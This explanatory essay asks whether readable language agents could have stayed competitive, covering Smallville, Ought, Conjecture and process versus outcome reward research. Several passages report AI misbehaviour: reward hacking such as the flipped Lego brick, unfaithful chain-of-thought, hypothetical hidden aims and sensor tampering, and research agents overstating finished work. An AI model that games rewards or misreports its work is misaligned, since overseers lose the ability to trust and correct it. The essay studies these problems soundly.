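# Could readable AI agents have been kept competitive through research or policy?

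## Readable agents and what keeping them competitive would have required

A *language agent* is a computer program that repeatedly calls a large language model and keeps the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in text files. (A large language model is a neural network, like the one behind ChatGPT, trained on an enormous amount of writing to continue whatever text it receives.) The model handles one request at a time, and the program decides what goes into each request and what to do with the reply. Anyone who opens the files can read in ordinary English what the agent is trying to do and what it will try next.

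In 2023 some philosophers and AI safety researchers hoped that advanced AI would be built as readable agents, because people could check and correct these far more easily than a bare neural network. But the strongest agents since then have been trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's internal numbers based on how well it succeeds, and the text these models write as they work has become a less reliable guide to what they do. Whether research or policy could have kept readable designs competitive depends on how those designs worked, why people thought them safer, and what a company would have given up by sticking with them.

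### Smallville

The main example in the safety argument was a simulated village called Smallville. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes its 25 characters, each a language agent running on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. Each character began as one paragraph of English. John Lin, for instance, keeps a pharmacy, loves to help people and lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy. The program split the paragraph into phrases and stored each one as an initial memory.

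From then on everything the character perceived went into a list called the memory stream. An entry holds a sentence ("The refrigerator is empty"), the time the program created it and the time the program last used it. The list soon outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the program scores the entries and sends only the best ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scales each term to run from 0 to 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the memory was last retrieved. For importance, the program asks the model to rate the memory from 1 to 10; cleaning the room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8. For relevance, the program turns the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, so even in Smallville one part of the selection has no explanation in English.

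Park and colleagues found that raw observations were not enough. When a user asked the character Klaus Mueller whom he would like to spend an hour with, he picked the neighbour he ran into most often, though the two had never had a real conversation. They therefore added a step called reflection. When the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the program gives the model the latest 100 entries and prompts it for the three questions that could best be answered from them. The program then retrieves memories relevant to each question and prompts the model for conclusions that cite the supporting entries by number. One conclusion, citing entries 1, 2, 8 and 15, was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

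Conclusions go back into the memory stream, where later ones can build on them, and a reader can trace the cited entry numbers back to the original observations. But the model wrote those citations too, and nothing in the program guarantees that entries 1, 2, 8 and 15 actually produced the conclusion that cites them.

Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one. The model therefore drafts a plan for the day in five to eight chunks, then breaks the chunks into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The program adds the plan to the memory stream and, at every time step, prompts the model to decide whether the character should carry on or react to something new.

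In the best-known run, Park and colleagues gave one character the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two game days, characters spread the invitations by conversation, and five arrived at the café at the right time. The experiment showed that text files can keep an agent coherent over time. It showed much less about ability, because the 100 evaluators ranked how believable the agents' answers were, not how well the agents got things done.

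### Why readable files looked safer

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this design makes such a catastrophe less likely. They cared less about the text itself than about how the program uses it. The code gives the model the sentences filed as goals and beliefs and asks for a plan that serves those goals, so the program determines the role of each sentence. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they drew on an old theory of mind, which holds that thinking happens in an inner language, and wrote that for these agents, "their language of thought is English!"

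Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claimed that this eases three problems that make it hard to align ordinary AI systems, meaning to build them so that they are acceptably unlikely to seek power.

Reward misspecification arises because a reinforcement learning system is trained to maximize a mathematical score, and people are bad at writing scores that capture what they want. Researchers tried to teach a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding the height of the red brick's underside, but the system learned to flip the red brick over instead. In a boat-racing game, another system circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. A language agent has no such score to exploit. Its user writes "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model uses common sense to work out what the user means.

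Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is specified correctly, because a system may learn to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. In a new setting with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys for their own sake. Another agent, trained to find a yellow diagonal line, tended to choose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini pointed out that one can tell a language agent which of the two matters, and that an agent that knows what keys are for will stop collecting them when it has enough.

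Neural networks are uninterpretable because nobody can read their reasons off their vast number of parameters, but an agent's list of goals and its plan are readable by anyone. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conceded that the language model inside the agent is still just as opaque. They compared it to the neurons that underlie a person's reasons, which we don't need to read to predict people well enough.

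This concession is the argument's weakest point, because the model inside the agent could develop aims of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that the model does not know its replies are driving an agent, that its parameters do not change while the agent runs, and that any plot it stored for later would be readable in the memory file. They also knew of experiments in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 gave reasons that left out what had actually influenced them, but could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. Their answer is fairly good for a model trained only to predict text. It fails once a developer trains the model on the agent's own tasks, because that training teaches the model which outputs lead to which results.

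### The estimate, and the bet inside it

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put numbers on the benefit. They started from a 2021 calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the danger into steps and multiplied their probabilities. If somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), the last four steps give the chance of a "misalignment catastrophe", in which humans permanently lose control. AGI here means roughly an AI that can pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then worked through two examples, one with large reductions in the probabilities and one with modest reductions.

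| Step, given the steps before it | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones of similar ability | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that set off power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
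| All four together | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Their main estimate, a reduction in risk of "approximately one order of magnitude", lies between the two examples, which reduce it by factors of about 200 and 5. These figures illustrate a judgement and are not based on experiments. They also exclude harm that people deliberately use AI to cause, a limit that Kirk-Giannini restated in a later reply to a critic.

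For competition, it matters more that the revised figures include a guess about how widely developers would adopt language agents. If the risk were 0.05% with AGI built as language agents and 10% otherwise, an even chance of adoption would leave the risk at about 5%. Cutting the risk tenfold, to 1%, would require adoption to be about 90% likely. The design could therefore be as safe as its defenders thought and still make little difference if companies preferred something else.

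Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected companies to want language agents because they could plan over longer periods than a bare model, were easy to instruct, and could explain themselves, which governments, firms and consumers all prefer. They expected the safety benefits to attract further investment. They also called for prioritizing research into what language agents could do, and wanted each marginal investment in AI capabilities to go to language agents instead of reinforcement learning agents.

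"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" acknowledges that language agents might struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and that investment would shift to reinforcement learning if they fell behind. The paper proposes a hybrid that confines reinforcement learning to modules for narrow tasks. It also suggests that the safest path might be to keep a model of about GPT-4's ability and improve the memory and tools around it. A company that did this would have been selling products with GPT-4-level reasoning while its rivals trained better models.

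Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted a version on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where the first comment raised the same problem. The commenter said that as the world changes, the model inside the agent will lack concepts it needs, and asked whether everyone must then wait for humans to invent the concept, write a good deal about it, and retrain the model. "That seems too slow/uncompetitive?" Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that new concepts arrive slowly enough for retraining to keep up, and that new facts about the world were the harder issue. Neither remark addresses a rival system that learns by trial and error and need not wait for human writing.

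### What changed after 2024

That rival appeared in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, followed soon afterwards by R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were *reasoning models*, which write out a long stretch of working before answering. In training, an automatic check decides whether the answer is right, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to right answers. Developers began with mathematics and code because, as *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking* explains, reinforcement learning on this scale needs deterministic and stable feedback. They then extended the approach to agents that act, see what happens and revise their plans. The Smallville program took a sentence filed as a plan and had the character carry it out. Reasoning models also write text, often pages of it, but no program fixes what role that text plays, so the model may depend on it for everything or for very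 little.

### The terms

A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes as working before it answers or acts. *Outcome-based reinforcement learning* rewards a model for the final result, whatever reasoning led to it. In *latent reasoning*, a model reasons in internal numerical states without writing the reasoning down.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. Fluent reasoning is not necessarily faithful. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes William Merrill, a computer scientist who worked on a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In the same article, Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to be faithful.

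*Monitorability* is how well an observer can tell, from the text or actions available, what a model is doing and whether it is misbehaving. Researchers test monitorability and faithfulness differently. In the faithfulness test in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a second model reads the chain of thought for one question and predicts the first model's answer to a slightly altered question. If the chain of thought improves the prediction, it carried information about how the first model decides. In the monitorability test, researchers plant something that changes the model's answer, then check whether a monitor who reads only the chain of thought can detect the influence.

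Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed with two case studies, in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, that either faithfulness or monitorability can be present without good evidence of the other. In one, a model looked for security flaws in code. Tampering with its internal states gave some evidence that a written reasoning step influenced its verdicts. Yet a jury of three other models graded only 42% of 59 analyses correctly, even with access to the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference solution. Always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. In the other study, a monitor could tell when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so we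 can learn little about the reasoning text from the monitor's success.

A *legible agent* is an AI agent whose goals, plans and reasoning people can read in ordinary language, and whose text matches what drives its actions. A visible chain of thought alone does not make an agent legible. Language agents were one attempt to build a legible agent, and a reasoning model with a faithful chain of thought would be another. The *legibility cost* is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable.

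### What would count as realistic

Keeping readable agents competitive required either reducing the competitive disadvantage of being readable or finding someone to bear it. A measure to do this was realistic if it met three conditions. It had to work technically, so that the text stayed readable and kept matching what the model did. A company with strong rivals had to be able to bear the disadvantage. And whoever bore it needed a reason or a duty to do so, such as customers who would not buy an opaque system, competitors who had accepted the same burden, or a law.

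Researchers, companies and lawmakers tried or proposed four kinds of measure. Process supervision judges each step of the reasoning as well as, or instead of, the final result. Legibility-preserving training still rewards results but arranges the rest of the training to keep the chain of thought readable and informative. Commitments between companies would stop any one of them from gaining an edge by giving up readable reasoning. Regulation of training methods would make readable reasoning a legal requirement. Companies might decline to use a training method that works if it puts them at a disadvantage. A commitment or a law can require them to accept that disadvantage, but it still depends on having a method that works.

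## Agents built from small readable steps: Ought and Conjecture

Before reasoning models arrived, two small organisations, the non-profit research lab Ought and the AI safety company Conjecture, tried to build capable systems from parts that a person could understand one at a time. Neither design led the field in capability. One possible explanation is that structure built by hand always performs worse than structure a model learns, in which case more research would have changed little. Another is that too few people worked on the idea.

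### Factored cognition

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded Ought. According to Open Philanthropy, an early funder, Ought aimed to organize the thinking of people and machines so that the combined system stays aligned with human interests. Its central idea was *factored cognition*, which means splitting a long task into short ones that each make sense alone. A person can then demonstrate a short task, or judge a model's attempt at it, without judging the whole. Deciding how to split a task is also a short task, so a model could eventually do that too. Ought's early experiments were small, and Stuhlmüller acknowledged that participants already knew the research behind the experiments.

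In "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" (2022), Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue for Ought's approach. If you want to know whether iron supplements would help you, you can specify what kind of iron and what benefit you mean, then search for papers. For each paper, you ask whether it addresses your question, whether its subjects resemble you, and whether it is a randomized trial with a low risk of bias. You discard the papers that fail and summarize the rest, or relax the question if none are left. Someone else can check each step. The alternative is to train a neural network to go straight from question to answer, rewarding it when people like the answer.

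Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that rewarding results would become dangerous as systems grew more capable. A weak system might exploit a flawed score by flipping a Lego brick, but a capable one could tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions. If developers instead choose each part because they have good reason to think it does its job, there is no overall score to game. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected the approach to help with questions such as thirty-year forecasts, where nobody can collect enough results to train on.

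A system can be built from separate parts and still be unreadable. MuZero, which learned to play Go and chess at expert level, contains three neural networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusts all three together to choose winning moves, so none of them has to represent anything a person would recognize. The same could happen to a readable system if its developers started with meaningful steps and then trained them all together to improve the final result. The result would get better, but the steps would gradually stop matching their labels.

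For this reason Stuhlmüller and Byun called training on outcomes an "attractor", a state that is hard to leave once the field enters it. They suggested that readable systems could be an attractor too. Such a system might contain an evaluator that rejects any change that makes a component less understandable, even if the change improves results. They admitted that this attractor looked much narrower. A commenter asked why the people running the system would install such an evaluator while under strong pressure to improve results. The commenter thought modularity had a better chance if it saved money, for instance because many products could share one vision component.

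In 2022 most software still used machine learning only for small, understandable steps, so Stuhlmüller and Byun thought readable systems could still win. They also acknowledged "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning" in computer vision and language processing, where learned systems had already replaced structured ones. They hoped that early advanced systems would cause visible trouble and that people would then switch to readable ones for the most important uses, which would be possible only if somebody had already made the readable ones good enough.

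### Finding the step that failed

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tried to do so for questions about scientific papers. Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant. To answer a question about a paper, Elicit used a small model to pick the most relevant paragraph and passed it to OpenAI's language model text-davinci-002.

To improve this program, the team ran it on papers for which they had correct answers. After each run, they opened a record of every model call in ICE, a viewer they had built, and looked for the step that had gone wrong. They rewrote that step or split it into smaller ones, then ran the program again.

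One task was to determine whether a clinical trial had used a placebo. Elicit's existing method got 14 of 48 trials wrong. All 14 did have a placebo, and each time the first step had missed the paragraph that said so most clearly. The team therefore wrote a program with two lines of reasoning, one about the groups in the trial and one that went through the paper paragraph by paragraph. On a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania, a simplified version of the run goes like this:

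1. The model compares paragraphs in pairs to find those that best describe the groups in the trial. It prefers paragraph 12 to paragraph 7, for example.
2. From the best paragraphs, it names two groups: azithromycin and placebo.
3. The program repeats the search for each group and the model writes a description. The placebo group received the same liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle.
4. The program asks whether either group looks like a placebo group. The model answers yes.
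5. The program asks whether participants could tell which group they were in. The model answers yes again. A placebo that people can recognize does not count, so this line of reasoning ends in "Unclear".
6. The program asks the model about every paragraph separately. One paragraph describes the identical bottles, and the model answers that there was a placebo.
7. A fixed rule combines "Unclear" and "Yes" into a final "Yes".

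The final answer is right, but step 5 looks wrong, because the model had just written that the bottles were identical. Anyone reading the record can spot this in seconds. Reppert and colleagues found that whenever the first line of reasoning identified a likely placebo group, it went on to cast doubt on whether participants were unaware of which treatment they were getting. Almost all the improvement came from step 6, and the part modelled on how the researchers themselves read papers contributed very little. They could not have learned this from the final answers alone.

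The design also guarantees that the result of step 7 comes from the two written answers, because the rule applied there receives nothing else. Reppert and colleagues pointed out that nobody can verify that a chain of thought produced the model's answer. But the computation within each call to text-davinci-002 remained opaque.

The program made many more model calls than the old method, which made one call to text-davinci-002 per question. If the azithromycin paper had 50 paragraphs, finding the best one would take 49 comparisons. The program runs that search once for the groups, once for each group's description and once to describe the placebo. Step 6 adds another 50 calls, which would bring the total to about 250. The method also took a lot of human work. Two hired workers separately wrote a reference answer for each question, and an Ought employee reviewed both answers and usually had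 to change them substantially. Then a developer had to study the failures and invent a better step.

For the other tasks, the team looked for steps that would work on any question. They had text-davinci-002 estimate how likely it would be to reply that a given paragraph did not mention the answer. Paragraphs with a low estimate went to the answering step, along with a few worked examples from experts. The team developed this method on questions about who took part in a trial and whether participants kept to the treatment, then applied it to questions about language-processing research.

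| Task | Elicit's existing method | Best new program | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Name the experiments in the paper | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| Name the groups in each trial | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

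These gains are large, but they are weaker evidence about readable reasoning than they seem. A simple rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label", without a language model, got 94% on the first task but only 10% on descriptions. Reppert and colleagues explained that their programs mostly helped by letting the model make better use of long papers. Text-davinci-002 could handle only 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, including its answer, and a longer limit removes much of the need for this help. The most useful general step was a probability estimate, which doesn't give a reason that anyone can read.

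The team also kept whichever changes brought the answers closer to the reference answers, so they were using outcomes to choose the process. That is sensible engineering, but it doesn't test the claim that mattered most to Ought, that good steps can be trusted on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Reppert and colleagues wrote that readable programs were ahead because language models were weak and complex tasks needed many calls. They expected that, without infrastructure to support readable programs at scale, "outcome-based training will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". They proposed having language models design, debug and repair the steps, while people could still inspect them.

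### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, a February 2023 proposal, started from a similar idea but added a limit on ability. Conjecture wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It did not plan to simulate brain cells. A part could be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it behaved like the piece of human reasoning it stood for and did nothing unexplained in the background.

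Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing why. Developers usually make AI more capable by adding more Magic. Conjecture wanted to use as little as possible and mark where it appeared, much as the programming language Rust makes programmers write "unsafe" above code that gives up its usual memory protections. With every part understood or marked, developers could predict what the whole system could do and keep it near human level, where societies have long experience with rules and institutions. As a test, replacing the people in any scheme with these systems should not drastically change how the scheme works.

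Ought had set no such limit. Conjecture's limit, like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's suggestion of staying with a GPT-4-level model, would have put a company at a disadvantage even if the technology worked. Conjecture conceded that its path to advanced AI, cognitive emulation, was slower. In a footnote, it compared cognitive emulation to the chess program Deep Blue, which took a great deal of specialized human work, and the faster path to AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself and is stronger and in some sense simpler.

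Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* proposal contained no experiment, and the company withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI. Withholding them made it hard for anyone else to contribute. One reader on the website LessWrong complained that the plan was disconnected from all other work and would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful.

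Conjecture later described the idea in more commercial terms, as training language models for specific tasks, using them sparingly and automating real workflows. In June 2026, *Redefining AI Safety* on the company's website still presented cognitive emulation as a new architecture under construction. Frontier AI had advanced without it, and Conjecture's work offers little evidence about why.

### Elicit after reasoning models

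Ought's programme continued as a business, Elicit, which became an independent company in September 2023 with $9 million in seed funding and more than 200,000 monthly users. Elicit announced another $22 million in February 2025, and by October 2026 it was advertising more than five million users. Ought itself seems to have done little since Elicit became independent. In September 2026, the latest updates on its website were still about ICE, Elicit and a tutorial on factored cognition.

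Elicit's *Against RL*, from January 2025, argued against reinforcement learning as the way forward but predicted that people would be "amazed and shocked" when it started working for language models. About two months later, Elicit's team began rebuilding the product around AI agents.

In a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, Stuhlmüller and Byun explained what they had kept. Stuhlmüller had recently asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a cancer drug. When asked afterwards, models replied that they had not analysed all 100. Stuhlmüller blamed training that rewards a convincing final report. Elicit's solution is its own small programming language. An agent writes a short program, for example to screen all the papers and then extract data from each, and Elicit's software runs it exactly as written. Byun said that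 document 9,999 therefore gets the same treatment as document 5.

This preserves part of factored cognition. A user can see which steps ran and on which papers, but the models that carry out the steps come from companies such as Anthropic and Google and are trained on outcomes. Byun had also become less confident in step-by-step checking. The team had learned from building ICE that reading everything a model did is slow and does not scale, so Byun now also wanted independent checks, such as testing whether a conclusion changes when its inputs change. Stuhlmüller considered it an open question how much to check the process and how much to check the output.

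Elicit found customers who value a process they can inspect. Seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies use it, according to the interview, and some of them must justify claims about their drugs to regulators and insurers. Those companies have a reason to accept some drawbacks in exchange for legibility, but most buyers of AI don't have to defend each step to an outside authority.

### Hand-built structure or too little money

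In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson," the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but general methods that learn from more data and computing power overtake it. A hand-built step contains only what its designer knew and has to be improved by hand, while a learned system improves as computers get cheaper. The problem is worse on Ought's own account of attractors, because anyone who builds a good set of readable steps also gives rivals a starting point for training a stronger system that is no longer readable.

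Ought's budget suggests that work on readable agents may have been underfunded. By July 2022 Ought had received about $9 million in grants, according to figures on the EA Forum, and it relied on a language model that OpenAI had trained. Stuhlmüller and Byun also thought DeepMind and OpenAI favoured training on outcomes partly as a matter of taste, even for tasks where it worked worse. If so, the readable approach may have fallen somewhat behind before anyone had tested it fairly.

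Of the two explanations, the bitter lesson better fits what happened as money arrived and models improved. If Ought's designs had mainly lacked money, a richer Elicit should have been able to extend its fixed steps and stay competitive. Instead, it spent much of 2025 rebuilding those steps so that agents could choose which to take. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that a system with too much fixed in advance runs into "the bitter lesson issue". Better models also weakened the main advantage that Reppert and colleagues had measured, because a model that can read a whole paper has less need for a program to find the right paragraph.

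There is some evidence on the other side. In August 2026 Elicit reported that its Research Agent, which adds reasoning guidance and process checks to the underlying models, covered 76.7% of the key considerations in difficult drug-development decisions, compared with 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 Max. Elicit designed the benchmark to reward the kind of reasoning its product encourages, so a lead of eight points is not strong evidence. But it suggests that structure can still help on questions whose answers can't be checked quickly, which is where Stuhlmüller and Byun had expected it to help most.

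A better test would give two teams the same model and the same large budget, have one build readable steps and the other train for results, and see whether the gap between their results grows with the budget. Neither Ought's experiments nor Elicit's benchmark comes close to that. Still, Elicit did not return to hand-built steps after receiving $31 million in investment, and its advantage now depends on models that other companies trained on outcomes. More money in 2022 would probably have produced better tools for checking AI research, and perhaps automated the design of steps sooner, but it probably would not have kept hand-built programs at the frontier once models could learn to plan.

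## Rewarding each reasoning step: process supervision from 2022 to 2026

Ought and Elicit built their reasoning steps by hand, which made the steps slow to improve. With process supervision, the model writes its own steps, people judge a sample of them, and a second model learns from those judgements to grade the rest. OpenAI had some evidence in 2023 that this might also produce the most capable models, which would have given companies a commercial reason to keep reasoning that a person could check line by line.

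### How a process reward model works

A language model might solve arithmetic problems by writing one step per line. People label each step in some of its solutions as right or wrong. Researchers then train a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step in a new solution is correct. This second model is a *process reward model*. An *outcome reward model* learns only from whether each solution's final answer was right.

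A solution that Uesato, Kushman and colleagues published in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) shows why the difference matters. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use in two days? The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. The answer is right, but the reasoning in the middle is nonsense. Suppose a process reward model gives the three parts of this solution scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The usual way to score the whole solution is to multiply them:

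0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41

A check against the answer key gives the same solution a 1, exactly what a flawless solution would get.

Multiplying the step scores gives an estimate of the probability that every step is right. It also slightly penalizes long solutions, since ten steps scored 0.95 each multiply to 0.60. Some researchers use the lowest step score instead, which would be 0.5 here.

Developers can use these scores in two ways. In selection, the solver writes many solutions and the developer keeps the one with the best score, without changing the solver. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward, and the solver learns to write whatever scores well. A flaw in the reward model does limited harm in selection, because solutions exploit it only by chance, but reinforcement learning rewards the solver for finding the flaw and exploiting it repeatedly.

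### DeepMind's comparison on school arithmetic

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Annotators checked each of the model's solutions against a reference solution and marked the model's first major mistake. Steps before the mistake were labeled correct, and the step containing it and all later steps were labeled incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

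The team measured how often the final answer was wrong and, separately, how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step. The solution about Tyrion's masks has the right answer but a faulty step, so it counts only as the second kind of error. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a vote or a reward model chose among them.

| How the solver learned | How the team chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite right answer |
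|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
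| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The solvers in the top two rows have nearly the same accuracy, but the one rewarded for answers reached right answers through faulty steps far more often than the one trained by imitation. A customer who only wanted answers would hardly notice the difference. The solver rewarded for answers also needed much less human input, at one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for imitation.

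The bottom two rows are more surprising, because the outcome reward model kept the steps about as sound as the process reward model did. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspected that the model found it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. They warned that this might not hold in domains other than mathematics, where a bad step can help produce a good result. For instance, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

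The differences among the best methods are too small to rank them. The 3.8% in the last row falls to 0.5% if both annotators had to see a mistake and rises to 7.1% if only one did. But the row shows that reinforcement learning from step scores can work on a small scale. The solver wrote 96 candidates for each step, and the program kept the one with the best score and continued from there. The solver then learned to imitate the results for at most five rounds.

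### The negative alignment tax

OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built their reward models from GPT-4 and used MATH, a set of challenging mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions were selected because the current process reward model scored them highly despite a wrong final answer, so the model had missed at least one mistake. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as useful as selecting at random.

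The solver then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did slightly better than taking the most common answer. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

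The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison was uneven. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of people to label them. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. This is probably because most attempts at a hard problem go wrong somewhere, so a reward model learns little from a label that marks only the whole attempt as wrong, and more from labels that show where it failed.

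An *alignment tax* is the performance a developer loses by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues considered process supervision safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, and in their experiments it also performed better. They wrote that it "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax" and hoped this would encourage others to use it. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, added "at least in the math domain". If the result had held generally, training models to reason legibly would have made them more capable, though developers would have had to pay for a lot of labelling.

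This evidence was encouraging, but it came entirely from using the judge to select among a solver's answers. Lightman and colleagues kept the solver fixed and deliberately left reinforcement learning for later. They had shown that step labels train a better judge, but nobody yet knew whether the judge would stay reliable once researchers trained a solver against it.

The process reward model already missed some mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each ball a different colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solver counted five ways for this to happen out of 30 and answered 1/6. The right answer is 1/3, because Bob's bag then has two balls of the colour Alice moved, and he can return either one. The reward model didn't catch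 the mistake. When it is only used to select solutions, this means one wrong answer, but in reinforcement learning it would have rewarded the solver for a plausible miscount.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned step rewards

DeepSeek barely evaluated the reasoning of R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, during training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it used fixed rules to check mathematical answers against known results and ran code against test cases. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers, whatever that reasoning said.

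For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and training compared each one with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 solutions are right and, ignoring the formatting reward, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes everything in a right solution more likely, including a mistaken line like "there are 2 days in a day". Over many problems, useful steps appear in right solutions more often than harmful ones do, so the model improves even though the reward doesn't identify which steps helped. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

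DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping them.

Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. A GSM8K solution has one calculation per line, but R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on one set of competition mathematics, and much of that was checking its work and changing its approach.

It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct. DeepSeek found that labels from models might not be good enough and that human labelling would not scale. Reasoning models probably made this harder because they correct themselves. R1-Zero, for example, learned to stop, write "wait" and try again. Uesato and colleagues' rule for annotators counts every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, even if the model notices the mistake and fixes it. A reward model trained on such labels would penalize self-correction, one of the most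 useful habits that reasoning models acquired.

DeepSeek's third reason was that a model in training "inevitably" exploits a learned reward model. Developers can retrain the reward model as they find its flaws, but this takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek avoided learned outcome rewards on reasoning tasks for the same reason. R1 needed a learned reward for general helpfulness. DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because using it for longer could lead to the same exploitation.

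DeepSeek still thought process reward models were good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, which fits what Lightman and colleagues had found. It explained the failure in a single paragraph without figures, and noted that its failures did not prove the method couldn't work. DeepSeek also had a more basic worry that human ideas about how to reason might keep a model from finding better ways. If so, asking people to endorse each step could hold a model back even if their labels are perfect.

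### What is known about OpenAI's o1

OpenAI had more reason than anyone to use process rewards in its first reasoning model, o1, and outsiders expected that it had. In December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning*, an attempt to reconstruct OpenAI's method, guessed that o1 probably used a process reward model for mathematics and code. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained without rewarding individual reasoning steps. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1, so a developer could reach o1's level on that test without process rewards, whatever method OpenAI had used.

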